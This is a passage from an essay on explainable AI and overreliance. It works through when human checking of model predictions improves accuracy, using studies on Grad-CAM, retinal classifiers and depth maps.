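This is higher than $q$ only if $c/f > q/(1 - q)$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, people must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In Kim and colleagues' study of ordinary objects, people with Grad-CAM maps rejected 44.8% of the wrong predictions and 29.2% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.5. With that ratio, they would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than 61% of the time.

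Fok distinguishes this goal, known as complementary performance, from appropriate reliance. Reliance can be outcome-graded, based on whether the person accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, or strategy-graded, based on whether trusting the model was sensible given what the person knew. A doctor who always accepts a reliable retinal model's predictions has a good strategy but will accept all of its mistakes.

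*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) shows that the effort of checking also affects overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, because using the explanation was then easier than solving the task alone. Explanations that were harder to understand increased it, and a bonus for correct answers reduced it. People gave up money to work with a model whose explanations were easier to understand.

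These results qualify Fok's argument more than they contradict it. Even when an explanation makes verification possible, people may not use it if checking takes too much effort. But effort and bonuses can help only when people can find evidence to check the prediction against, so paying an ophthalmologist untrained in this task to look longer at an optic disc would not reveal the patient's sex.

The stronger evidence against a broad version of the argument is that explanations have uses other than accepting or rejecting one prediction. The eyeliner images don't let a doctor verify a patient's haemoglobin, but they could lead a hospital not to use the classifier until someone fixes it. People eventually learned from the retinal explanations how to do part of the task themselves. Lang and colleagues say they designed their method for understanding models and datasets, and that it may not explain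 a particular prediction.

### When only part of an answer can be checked

After training, the ophthalmologists could check a retinal prediction to some extent, but they still shouldn't overrule the network. On pairs of photographs, they are right only 66% of the time, while the network is right 97% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the network's, a disagreement raises the probability that the network is wrong from 3% to about 6%. That might be a reason to look up the patient's record, but not to change the answer. If the doctors and the network make mistakes on the same eyes, a disagreement is even weaker evidence that the network is wrong.

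People can check only part of some answers. A viewer may be able to confirm that a depth map puts the wall behind the chair, but not that the wall is 4.2 metres away. Suppose that, in 100 rooms, a network gets the order of the objects right in 90 and the distances right in 80. If the distances are right only in rooms where the order is also right, then confirming the order raises the probability of correct distances from 80% to 89%. If the errors are unrelated, the probability stays at 80%. The viewer can't tell which is true by looking at the depth map, so someone has to measure the distances in enough rooms to find out.
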